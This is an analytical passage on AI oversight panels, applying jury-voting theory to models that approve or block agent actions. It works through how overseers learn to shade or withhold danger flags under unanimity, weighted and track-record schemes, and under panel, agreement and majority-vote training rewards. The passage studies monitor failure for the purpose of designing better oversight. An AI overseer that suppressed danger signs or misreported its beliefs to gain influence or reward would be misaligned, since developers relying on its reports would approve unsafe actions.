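Requiring fewer approvals reduces both errors in this example. Duggan and Martinelli prove that jurors are never less willing to convict, and sometimes more willing, when a conviction requires more votes. Here, overseers who see a danger sign never approve when seven approvals are enough, but they approve 48% of the time when ten are needed and 82% of the time when all twelve are. Each approval is therefore weaker evidence of safety under a stricter rule. Duggan and Martinelli also show that, when signals take two values and guilt and innocence are equally likely,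 a conviction is more likely to be mistaken under unanimity than under majority or supermajority rules, whatever the size of the jury. In the example, the share of approved actions that are unsafe is 28% under unanimity, 15% when ten must approve and 4% when seven must.

Under unanimity, identical copies of one model could not get their average error below 34.2%, because their shared equilibrium is already the best policy they can all follow. Overseers that can divide roles could reduce it to 30% if eleven of the twelve always approve and one follows its evidence. No combination of policies under this rule gets below 30%, which is also the error of a single member deciding alone.

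As in the panel of three, a small difference between overseers can start this division of roles, because once one becomes slightly stricter, the others do best to approve everything. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) reports that its companion paper traces the bad result for unanimity to unstable equilibria of this game. This instability makes the shared equilibrium a weaker prediction, but it does not make the rule safer in this example, where a panel that shifts to divided roles passes 30% of unsafe actions instead of 21%.

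### Larger panels

A developer might hope to restore the protection by adding overseers. With the same accuracy and losses, two overseers who must both approve have no reason to shade, and they pass 9% of unsafe actions. Three pass 14% in the shared equilibrium and twelve pass 21%. As the panel grows without limit, the share of unsafe actions that pass approaches

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{\gamma q}\right)^{q/(2q-1)},$$

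and the share of safe actions that the panel blocks approaches

$$1-\left(\frac{1-q}{\gamma q}\right)^{(1-q)/(2q-1)}.$$

At 70% accuracy and equal losses, these limits are 22.7% and 47.0%. Each new overseer brings new evidence, but every overseer also misreports more often, because approval from all the others seems to be stronger evidence of safety as their number rises. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under a rule requiring any fixed share of approvals short of unanimity, both error rates fall to zero as the panel grows, even when overseers report strategically.

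### How heavily the overseers weigh a miss

It is strange to assume that a developer who has chosen such a cautious rule considers misses and false alarms equally bad. Informative reporting becomes an equilibrium if one danger sign among twelve is enough to justify blocking. Eleven safe signs and one danger sign make safety about 4,800 times as likely as danger, so overseers would have to consider a miss at least 4,800 times as bad as a false alarm. Above about 26,000 times, they would flag even on a safe sign, because twelve safe signs would no longer justify approval.

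Less extreme weights still help. If overseers consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, they approve 49% of the time when they see a danger sign, and the unanimous panel lets only 0.5% of unsafe actions through. The best quota for those weights, which blocks an action on five flags, lets 0.9% through. But the unanimous panel blocks 86% of safe actions, compared with 28% under the five-flag rule. The unanimous panel's approvals are also less reliable, because 3.5% of the actions it approves are unsafe, compared with 1.3% under the five-flag rule.

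The protection therefore depends on how the overseers weigh the two errors. If they treat them equally, the panel passes 21% of unsafe actions, even when the developer considers a miss nine times as bad. The strict rule cannot make up for this difference because the overseers adjust their reports to the rule.

An overseer may not know exactly how accurate its colleagues are or how common unsafe actions are, but *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* shows that the problem with unanimity persists when jurors face this kind of ambiguity. Players also don't need to calculate the equilibrium exactly. In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, players use noisy data to choose how finely to distinguish between situations, and in the two-player unanimity game they can vote yes even more often than in the efficient Nash equilibrium. Communication matters more than either assumption. In Coughlan's defence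 of unanimity, jurors can share their evidence before they vote, which can remove their reason to misreport.

### When one danger sign can be decisive

The twelve overseers receive only weak evidence. Their strongest sign of danger is 7/3 times as likely to come from an unsafe action as from a safe one, so enough approvals in a row will always outweigh it. Real evidence varies in strength, and an overseer may occasionally find something that no number of approvals should outweigh.

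Even with more varied evidence, a unanimous panel may still make as many errors as a single overseer. In an example from Duggan and Martinelli, adapted here to oversight, each overseer sees an exponentially distributed score for how safe an action looks. The score averages twice as high for safe actions as for unsafe ones, the two kinds of action are equally common, and approving an unsafe action is as bad as blocking a safe one. Even the lowest possible score then only doubles the odds that an action is unsafe. A single overseer approves 25% of unsafe actions and blocks 50% of safe ones, and a unanimous panel of twelve, or of a thousand, has exactly the same error rates. As the panel grows, each overseer lowers the score at which it approves by just enough to cancel the benefit of the added evidence.

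In the published version of their paper (2001), Duggan and Martinelli show that, under unanimity, the probability of a mistake stays above zero in large juries if and only if there are no arbitrarily strong signals of innocence. They also give an example in which the bias towards convicting the innocent reverses. For an oversight panel, the equivalent signals are danger signs. For the probability of a mistake to approach zero as the panel grows, there must be, for any degree of confidence, a possible danger sign strong enough to justify it.

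Di Tillio and colleagues explain the condition by identifying whose signal decides the outcome. If each of the twelve overseers approves when its safety score exceeds a common cutoff, a panel that requires unanimity approves exactly when the lowest score exceeds that cutoff. If the panel requires only a fixed share of approvals, the deciding score comes from the middle of the ranking. In a large panel, chance hardly affects a middle score, which is close to one value for safe actions and another for unsafe ones. The lowest score stays at the edge of the distribution however many overseers there are, so it shows whether an action is safe only if very low scores can be arbitrarily strong evidence of danger.

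Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition. Logistic errors do not, although their distribution looks similar, because their extreme values are only moderately informative. If the scores of safe and unsafe actions follow two normal distributions of equal width, spaced so that a lone overseer is right 70% of the time, a unanimous panel of twelve passes about 14% of unsafe actions and blocks 21% of safe ones in the shared equilibrium. With a hundred overseers the figures are 6% and 14%, compared with 22% and 47% if each overseer saw a two-valued sign of the same accuracy. Unanimity works with normal errors, but its error rates fall slowly as the panel grows, whereas a majority of a hundred such overseers would almost never be wrong.

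Unanimity works much better than a majority rule for some tasks. Suppose twelve overseers are searching a long record for proof of wrongdoing, such as a command that copies passwords to an outside address. Each finds the proof in 20% of unsafe actions, independently of the others, and never finds it in a safe one. An overseer then does best to flag an action if it finds proof, since it has no reason to defer to its colleagues, and to approve otherwise, since it has no reason to object. If all twelve must approve, the panel blocks 93% of unsafe actions and no safe ones. If seven approvals were enough and overseers reported the same way, it would block only 2% of unsafe actions, because at least six overseers would have to find the proof.

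## Weighted votes and weights earned from past reports

Equal votes work well when overseers are equally accurate, but models differ in accuracy, as the judges in *AURA-Eval* did. Equal votes are then a poorly chosen rule, and overseers with a common interest can again have a reason to misreport. A developer can remove that reason by giving more accurate overseers more weight. But if the weights depend on past reports, an overseer that wants influence has a new reason to misreport.

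### The best weights for independent overseers

Suppose that overseer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ in both states and that the overseers' errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, its flag multiplies the odds of danger by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and its clearance divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Let $x_i$ be $+1$ for a flag and $-1$ for a clearance, $\mu$ the prior probability of danger and $t$ the decision threshold. The panel should block the action when

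$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\sum_i x_i w_i>\ln\frac{t}{1-t},\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If both states are equally likely and both errors equally bad, the two outer terms are zero and the side with more total weight wins. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies this problem for people who share a goal but differ in ability. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states the theorem and cites Nitzan and Paroush for a proof.

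An overseer that is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero. The weight rises to 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. Each weight depends only on the overseer's own accuracy, but its effect depends on the rest of the panel. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best policy is to let the third decide alone. If the first improves to 65%, the best policy is a simple majority vote. In another example, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. The best weights raise this to 92.7%, because the weak members then affect the result only when the strong ones disagree.

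An overseer whose accuracy differs between dangerous and safe cases needs one weight for its flags and another for its clearances. In the earlier panel of three, whose members raise many false alarms, a flag should have a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.4)=0.81$ and a clearance a weight of $\ln(0.6/0.1)=1.79$.

### One strong overseer and two weak ones

Consider a panel in which one overseer is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. Safe and unsafe actions are equally common, the errors are equally bad, and two flags block. If all three report what they see, the majority is right with probability

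$$0.9\,(1-0.4^2)+0.1\times0.6^2=0.792.$$

The panel is less accurate than its best member. But if one weak overseer always flags and the other always clears, their votes cancel, the strong overseer decides, and the panel is right 90% of the time.

This arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. The strong overseer's vote always decides the outcome, so it should follow its signal. The weak overseer that always flags can change the outcome only when the strong one also flags. The odds of danger are then 9 to 1. If the weak overseer's own signal indicates safety, the odds fall only to 6 to 1, so it should still flag. The same reasoning applies to the weak overseer that always clears, with danger and safety swapped.

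Informative reporting is also an equilibrium here, because neither weak overseer can raise accuracy by changing its reports alone. If only one starts to flag everything, accuracy falls to 75%. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich use a version with an infallible expert to show that, under the best equal-vote rule, a panel can be in an informative equilibrium and still do worse than it could. Two weak copies of one model would probably keep reporting informatively, since 79.2% is the best accuracy they can achieve with a shared policy.

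With correct weights, the vote is right 90% of the time without any misreporting. The strong overseer's weight of 2.20 exceeds the weak ones' combined 0.81, so it decides every case. The weak overseers' reports never change the decision, so they have no incentive either to misreport or to be honest. Honest reports would still be useful to an engineer reading the log. If the strong overseer flags a case, the chance of danger is 95% when both weak ones agree and 80% when both disagree. If the weak overseers' reports always cancel out, the engineer can't tell these cases apart.

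Informative reporting is an equilibrium under any optimal rule, as explained earlier, and the best weighted rule is optimal however unequal the members are. Under the best equal-vote rule, informative reporting may not be an equilibrium. In another example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, one of two members is infallible, the other is nearly so, and one state is slightly more likely. The best equal-vote rule settles ties in favour of the more likely state. The fallible member should then always vote for the less likely state, because this lets the infallible member decide the outcome.

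Giving one overseer all the power creates a risk that this model does not include. If that overseer is faulty or has aims of its own, the other members can no longer protect the panel.

### Abstaining and the swing voter's curse

Weak overseers could also defer by abstaining. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) identified the reason to do so and called it the *swing voter's curse*. McMurray (2013) explains in *Aggregating Information by Voting* that the other voters are more likely to be right than wrong, so an additional vote is most likely to change the result when it is mistaken.

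Suppose one of the two weak overseers abstains and a coin toss settles ties. The other's vote then matters only if it disagrees with the strong overseer, who is right in six out of seven such disagreements. By voting, the weak overseer lowers the panel's accuracy from 90% to 75%. Unlike the cancelling votes, abstention is a policy both weak overseers can share, so identical copies could adopt it. They would still need to abstain together, because accuracy also falls to 75% if only one abstains.

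Apart from partisans, voters in the 1996 model either know the right answer or know nothing. McMurray lets expertise vary continuously, so everyone has at least a tentative opinion. Many still abstain, but people with moderate expertise keep voting even in very large electorates, because a margin of one or two votes among thousands is only weak evidence about which side is right. Turnout in simple examples approaches 50% to 60%, and McMurray proves that equilibrium participation is optimal. Compulsory voting would do worse because choosing to vote is a sign of expertise. Letting overseers abstain could therefore give a panel a rough form of weighting when the developer doesn't know how accurate they are, provided each overseer knows how reliable its own evidence is.

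### Learning weights from a track record

A developer who learns the truth about past cases can use them to set the weights. One standard method is *multiplicative weight updating*, which reduces an overseer's weight each time it does badly. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, describe a version called weighted majority. Applied to a panel, it works as follows:

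1. Every overseer starts with a weight of 1.
2. Overseer $i$ states a probability $p_i$ that the action is unsafe.
3. The panel blocks the action if the weighted average of these probabilities is at least one half.
4. Once the truth is known, the developer calculates each overseer's loss $\ell_i$, a number from 0 to 1. The *absolute loss* is the distance between $p_i$ and the truth, which is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one.
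5. The developer multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\ell_i$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is below one half, and repeats the process from step 2.

With a learning rate of 0.2, an overseer that gave an unsafe action a 90% chance of being unsafe keeps 98% of its weight, while one that gave it a 30% chance keeps 86%. After ten such cases, they have 82% and 22% of their starting weights.

The guarantee is strong when overseers report honestly. In a randomised version, the panel blocks with a probability equal to the weighted average. If any one of $n$ overseers has a total loss of $m$, the panel's expected loss is at most $(1+\eta)m+\ln(n)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For example, if the best of eleven overseers loses 1,000 points over 10,000 cases and the learning rate is 0.049, the panel's expected loss is at most about 1,098 points. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even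 if the overseers' errors are correlated.

The loss function must also reflect what the developer wants. Suppose overseers can only flag or clear, each wrong report loses one point, and one action in ten is unsafe. Over 100 cases, an overseer that follows a 70% accurate signal is wrong 30 times, while one that clears everything is wrong 10 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second overseer ends up with about eight times the weight of the first, although its reports contain no evidence. If a miss instead loses nine points and a false alarm still loses one, the ranking reverses, because the informative overseer loses 0.54 points per case on average and the one that always clears loses 0.90.

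### Overseers that want influence

Now suppose that an overseer wants as much future weight as possible. If it believes that an action is unsafe with probability $b$ and reports $p$, its expected absolute loss is

$$b(1-p)+(1-b)p=b+p(1-2b).$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is 0 if $b$ is below one half and 1 if it is above. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, an expert who believes 49% reports 0, which hides nearly all of its doubt. That could be dangerous in oversight. If eleven overseers each see a 30% chance that an action is dangerous, a developer with a 10% threshold should block it, but all eleven would report 0.

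The squared loss $(p-r)^2$, where $r$ is the truth, removes this incentive. Its expected value is lowest exactly when the report $p$ equals the belief $b$, so an overseer maximises its expected weight by stating its belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that an update rewards honesty if and only if it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a reward for a stated probability whose expected value is highest when the overseer states its true belief. The result also covers groups that coordinate their reports to maximise their combined weight.

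A developer who cares about absolute loss can still update the weights with a proper scoring rule, such as the spherical rule or the Brier rule, which is based on squared loss, but the performance guarantee is then weaker than the one for honest overseers. The table gives the panel's worst-case loss over a long run as a multiple of the best overseer's loss, which is measured from that overseer's true beliefs.

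| Overseers and method | Panel's worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Honest, weighted majority | At most 2 times |
| Influence-seeking, weighted majority with absolute loss | At least 4 times |
| Influence-seeking, weighted majority with the spherical rule | Between 2.2 and 3.41 times |
| Honest, randomised | About 1 time |
| Influence-seeking, randomised with the Brier rule | At most 2.62 times |

The factor of 4 comes from a case with two overseers who always report 0 and 1. The panel is wrong every time, and each overseer's report is wrong half the time. But whenever an overseer's report is wrong, its true belief is close to 50%, so the loss on its true beliefs is about a quarter of the panel's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild technical conditions, no method can match the best influence-seeking overseer in the long run under absolute loss, whether or not the method rewards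 honesty.

These results assume that an overseer cares about its absolute weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that its share of the total weight matters more, since doubling every weight changes nobody's influence. Under this assumption, even squared loss can reward misreporting. For example, an overseer might believe there is a 50% chance of danger while the other ten overseers all report zero. If the action is unsafe, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit the overseer keeps makes up a larger share of the total. It therefore does best to shift its report toward danger, to 57% when the learning rate is 0.3 or 51% when it is 0.05. If the others had all reported certain danger, it would understate its belief by the same amount.

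Freeman and colleagues correct this by comparing each overseer's loss with the panel's average. If $\pi_i$ is an overseer's current share, its next share is

$$\pi_i\Bigl(1-\eta\bigl(\ell_i-\textstyle\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The shares still add up to 1, and each overseer's next share falls linearly with its own loss. An overseer therefore maximises its expected next share by minimising its expected loss, which it does by reporting honestly if the loss is proper. With $K$ overseers and $T$ cases, the panel's expected loss exceeds the best overseer's by at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or about 310 points for eleven overseers and 10,000 cases. If the developer consults only one overseer per case to save money, the bound rises to $2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$, or about 6,960 points for the same panel, so the guarantee means little until there are many more cases.

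In practice, guaranteeing honesty reduced performance only slightly. Freeman and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of 267 American football games, and it performed almost identically to ordinary multiplicative updating on the same reports. Hedge, an algorithm that suits squared loss especially well but does not guarantee honesty, did better than both.

Their proof covers overseers that care only about the next round. For those that look further ahead, Freeman and colleagues offer another method, ELF-X. It keeps honesty optimal, but they could not prove that its average excess loss vanishes. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a later compromise whose excess loss is again of the order of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, though overseers may still gain by misreporting, by amounts that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) recommends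 updates that are linear in the loss, like Freeman and colleagues' own, because typical algorithms from two widely used families do not always make honest reporting optimal.

### Winner-take-all contests

A developer who tests several overseers and deploys only the one with the best score is running a contest. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show why this encourages exaggeration even when the score is proper. Suppose one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and its rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports honestly, it has a 20% chance of winning by its own estimate, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting more than 90% raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins if the event happens.

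People do behave this way. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball games told Kaggle that the winning method modelled both the games and the competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule can make honest reporting strictly best. They propose a lottery called ELF instead. Each of $n$ forecasters starts with a $1/n$ chance of winning, which rises or falls by $1/n$ times the difference between its score and the others' average. In the example above, with a score of 1 minus the squared error, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports honestly and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

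The small difference makes the incentive weak. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so the best of eleven overseers would win at most 18% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds one lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins most often. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent, which may not hold for overseers judging many actions by the same agent.

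Exaggeration does not always harm the combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. They add that better ways of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports.

### Weighting language models

Recent methods for language models estimate weights without any known correct answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the log-odds weights to questions with several options and infer each model's accuracy from how often the models agree.

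The inference is simple when there are two options and errors are independent. With $a_i=2p_i-1$, overseers $i$ and $j$ agree with probability $(1+a_ia_j)/2$. In the strong-and-weak panel, the strong overseer agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time. The only better-than-chance accuracies that fit these three agreement rates are 90% for the strong overseer and 60% for each weak one.

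Ai and colleagues tested combinations of four models on three tasks. With the four strongest models, replacing a simple majority with the weighted vote raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on preference judgements, from 89.3% to 90.4% on exam questions and from 85.2% to 85.8% on a maternal health task. On the exam questions, the best single model was more accurate still, at 91.0%.

Agreement can be misleading when overseers share errors. Suppose the two weak overseers are still right 60% of the time but are copies that always give the same report. Each agrees with the strong overseer 58% of the time, as before. The same calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for both copies and 58% for the strong overseer. A panel weighted by these estimates would follow the copies and be right only 60% of the time.

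*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, separately for each true answer. If these tendencies differ between the two answers, the best rule counts pairs of votes as well as single votes. With six models as judges, this method was right 90% of the time on relevance, 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for weights based on accuracy alone. In a later poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues report that this dependence is usually stronger between models from the same provider than between models from different providers, although not on every task.

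Both methods treat a judge's reports as random draws from a fixed distribution given the true answer. This doesn't require honesty, because a constant habit of shading reports becomes part of the judge's measured accuracy. But the guarantees do not cover overseers that change their reports in response to the weights, and the methods cannot recover evidence that an overseer withholds. If one member of a panel always votes to clear because the voting rule makes that its best policy, either method would come to give its votes no weight.

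## Which training rewards teach a model to shade its reports

The results so far assume that overseers have aims, such as a correct panel decision or more weight in later votes. Jurors have such aims before a trial starts, but a language model may have none. Developers train it with a reward, a number that scores its outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can therefore play the role that preferences play in jury theory. If a model earns a higher reward for clearing an action after seeing a sign of danger than for flagging it, training will make the model clear such actions more often, whether or not it has goals.

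### Three rewards for the same panel

A developer could reward an overseer when its own report is right (an individual reward), when the panel's decision is right (a panel reward), or when its report matches the majority (an agreement reward). The individual reward is closest to common practice. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards for matching a known correct answer as central to recent progress in reasoning. The agreement reward is attractive because it doesn't require a known correct answer.

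The earlier panel of three shows how much the choice of reward matters. Each overseer sees a danger sign in 90% of unsafe actions and 40% of safe ones, half of all actions are unsafe, and two flags block an action. Suppose each reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the other two overseers report what they see. The table shows how an overseer's average reward changes if it always flags actions with a given sign instead of always clearing them.

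| Reward | Flagging on a danger sign | Flagging on a safe sign | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | +0.25 | −0.25 | Following the signal |
| Panel | −0.015 | −0.135 | Clearing on both signs |
| Agreement | +0.32 | −0.02 | Following the signal, but only just on a safe sign |

The individual reward favours sincere reports, but the standard it sets for what to report may differ from the developer's. A reward for accuracy treats missed unsafe actions and false alarms as equally bad, so it teaches an overseer to flag an action only when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 50%. If unsafe actions are very rare, an overseer trained this way learns to approve everything.

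The agreement reward happens to favour informative reports in this panel. The margin is narrow after a safe sign because these overseers raise so many false alarms that a colleague still has a 47% chance of flagging.

### How the panel reward acts on an overseer

Training by reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which small changes to the model raise the reward fastest. Let $f_s$ be the probability that an overseer flags after signal $s$, and let $U$ be the panel's average reward, counted as the negative of its losses. Changing $f_s$ affects $U$ only when the overseer sees $s$ and its vote is pivotal. In those cases a flag avoids the loss $L_M$ if the action is unsafe and causes the loss $L_F$ if it is safe, so

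$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial f_s}=P(s,\text{piv})\bigl[P(\text{unsafe}\mid s,\text{piv})\,L_M-P(\text{safe}\mid s,\text{piv})\,L_F\bigr].$$

The decision threshold is $t=L_F/(L_F+L_M)$. If the two losses are scaled to add up to 1, this simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial f_s}=P(s,\text{piv})\,\bigl[P(\text{unsafe}\mid s,\text{piv})-t\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the comparison a strategic juror makes. For the individual reward, the same steps give $P(s)\,[P(\text{unsafe}\mid s)-t]$, which does not depend on the other overseers.

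Training can produce the effect the formula describes even if nobody calculates it. Suppose an overseer's reports are partly random, so that it sometimes flags and sometimes clears after the same danger sign. The developer scores each panel decision and makes the reports that preceded good decisions more likely. When the overseer's vote was not pivotal, the panel earned the same score whichever report it gave, so these updates cancel out over many cases. The net update comes from the pivotal cases, where the other overseers' signals provide the evidence that the pivotal argument describes. An overseer can therefore learn to shade its reports without reasoning about other overseers or having any indication that they exist.

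The pressure to shade is often weak. In the panel of three, the panel reward discourages flagging on a danger sign about one-seventeenth as strongly as the individual reward encourages it, so even a small individual component in the reward would outweigh that pressure. The effect is also hard to detect, because an experimenter would need roughly 10,000 decisions under each policy to reliably distinguish a panel that is right 82.5% of the time from one that is right 81% of the time.

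Like the incentive to misreport, the pressure can grow with the size of the panel before it shrinks. With eleven such overseers and a simple majority, the value in the table changes from −0.015 to −0.039, although a vote is pivotal in only 10% of cases. With 101 overseers, a vote is pivotal in 0.5% of cases and the value shrinks to −0.002. The panel reward doesn't train an overseer's reports in either direction if its vote is never pivotal, as is the case for the two weak overseers in the correctly weighted panel.

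Under a unanimity rule, the incentive to shade reports can grow as overseers shade more. In the panel of twelve overseers with 70% accuracy, all of whom must approve an action, approving on a danger sign raises an overseer's average reward by only 0.003 when the others report what they see, because the other eleven seldom all approve. Once the overseers approve on 40% of danger signs, the other eleven all approve more often, and the gain is 0.016. The gain peaks at about 0.028 when they approve on roughly 65% of danger signs, then falls to zero at 82%, the shared equilibrium calculated earlier. Training could therefore look harmless for a long time and then produce shading quite quickly.

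### Copies that share one set of weights

Panels often consist of copies of one model, as in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). If a developer trains the copies together, each update changes all of them, so training produces one policy for the whole panel. The gradient for that policy is the sum of the gradients for the individual copies. When the copies all act alike, this sum points in the same direction as the gradient for a single copy.

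McLennan's theorem covers only the best policy, which gradient methods may never find because they search locally. Emmons and colleagues extend the theorem to local optima when the agents share a policy. They also show that the result still roughly holds under small errors in the reward or the optimisation, and observe that developers who train several agents together commonly share weights between them.

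A model that learns to shade its reports on a panel may keep doing so when it works alone. In the panel of eleven copies, the best shared policy suppresses about one danger sign in six. If nothing in the model's input shows whether it is deciding alone, it will suppress the same share when a developer uses it as the only overseer, and its accuracy would be about 71% instead of 75%. Comparing its reports alone and on a panel would not reveal the shading, because the model behaves the same way in both settings. An investigator would have to compare it with a copy trained on the individual reward.

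### Rewarding agreement with the majority

An agreement reward can suppress correct reports that are unusual. Suppose that half of all actions contain a dangerous flaw. An overseer notices the flaw in 30% of the actions that have it and mistakenly sees one in 5% of those that don't. If it notices a flaw, the probability that the action is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.30}{0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.05}\approx0.86.$$

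The overseer has ten peers with the same abilities, who report what they see. Even if the flaw is real, six or more of them notice it only 4.7% of the time, so the overseer should expect about a 4% chance that most of its peers will flag the action. If it is rewarded for matching the majority, it gets more reward by reporting "safe", although it is 86% confident that the action is unsafe. Even if its own vote counted towards the majority, a flag would still match only 13% of the time.

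The three rewards lead to different behaviour in this panel of eleven, where six flags block an action.

| Reward | After noticing a flaw | After noticing nothing | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Flags | Clears | 54% |
| Panel (best shared policy) | Flags | Flags 34% of the time | 71% |
| Agreement | Clears | Clears | 50% |

The panel reward produces shading here too, but towards flagging. An overseer that notices nothing should put the probability of danger at 42% and would clear the action if it decided alone. On the panel, its vote changes the result only if five others have flagged, which almost never happens without a real flaw, so it does better to flag. Majority rule is a poor choice for this kind of evidence. With a quota of two flags, overseers who report what they see would be right 89% of the time. Changing the quota would not help under the agreement reward,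 because nobody flags anything.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a version of this reward for people, called *output agreement*, which pays a participant whose report matches a peer's. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, these schemes are games of guessing the majority opinion, because private information is unlikely to appear in anyone else's report. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, state that honesty is still an equilibrium for two-valued signals exactly when, after either signal, a peer is more likely to have received the same signal than the other one. The flaw example fails this test because, when an overseer notices a flaw, the chance that a given peer noticed it too is only 26%.

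Passing the test may not be enough when suspicion comes in degrees. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, each participant's signal is the sum of a shared value and a private error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and participants should report "high" when their signal exceeds 0.1. Someone with a signal of 0.11 expects a peer's signal to be closer to the average of zero. The peer's signal is therefore more likely to be below 0.1 than above it, so reporting "low" earns a higher expected reward. If the participants nearest the cutoff switch, the effective cutoff rises to perhaps 0.13, which gives the next group a reason to switch. Eventually everyone reports "low". A cutoff of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it starts the same kind of drift. Gradual training on agreement could move an overseer's flagging cutoff similarly.

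### Majority votes as training labels

Developers already train language models on a reward of this kind. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer serves as the label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, the model gave 64 answers to each question, and training used 32 of them.

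One model with seven billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems without access to any correct answers. Trained models were also more accurate than a majority vote of the original model's answers.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still produces correct rewards. Early in training on the competition problems, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly earned nothing. This doesn't help when the only possible reports are safe and unsafe, because a wrong label then rewards every wrong report and penalises every right one.

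*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this two-answer case and separates two sources of wrong labels. A small sample may by chance have a different majority from the one the model would produce in the long run, and more samples quickly reduce this error. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong label more likely. For instance, a model that is right 40% of the time on some kind of case will produce a wrong majority about 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% with 101.

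Training then reinforces whichever answer won the majority. He et al. prove that, if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. In their experiments with a small model, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on true answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. The earlier *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also reports that models came to optimise consistency instead of correctness.

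Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training and found that the model got worse at 21.6% of them and newly learned only 0.7%. Most of the apparent progress came from problems the model could already solve. For one small model, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing, but only 3.3% after it had settled. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop, in which a popular wrong answer becomes the label, correct answers earn no reward, and the wrong answer becomes more popular.

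The failures are not universal. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the strongest of three models got worse on only 0.8% of problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 53.8% for the weakest. A study by He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong.

These results show that an agreement reward can eliminate correct minority answers, as the flaw example predicts, but not that the models misreported. A model that stops giving the correct answer may no longer favour it, or may still favour it but have learned not to give it. We can't tell which from records of final answers. In both cases, a developer who relies on the reports loses the correct answer.

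### Shading that comes from learned predictions

An overseer might also learn to predict the consequences of its reports and then choose the report with the better predicted outcome. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* models players who act on machine-learned predictions. Each player has a noisy sample of past outcomes, which depend on how all the players behave. A learning algorithm either makes a separate prediction for each signal or pools several signals into one prediction, whichever should have the smaller error on new data. In equilibrium, the players' behaviour generates the same outcomes that the algorithms learned from. The players need not understand that they are in a game. With perfect data, the model reduces to Nash equilibrium, provided the algorithms may treat every signal separately.

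In the two-player jury version, a reform passes only if both players approve it. Good and bad reforms are equally common, and each player's signal is right two-thirds of the time. Passing a good reform gains 1, and passing a bad one loses 5/8. In the efficient Nash equilibrium, players always approve after a good signal and half the time after a bad one. With a certain amount of noise in the data, the approval rate after a bad signal rises to about 59%.

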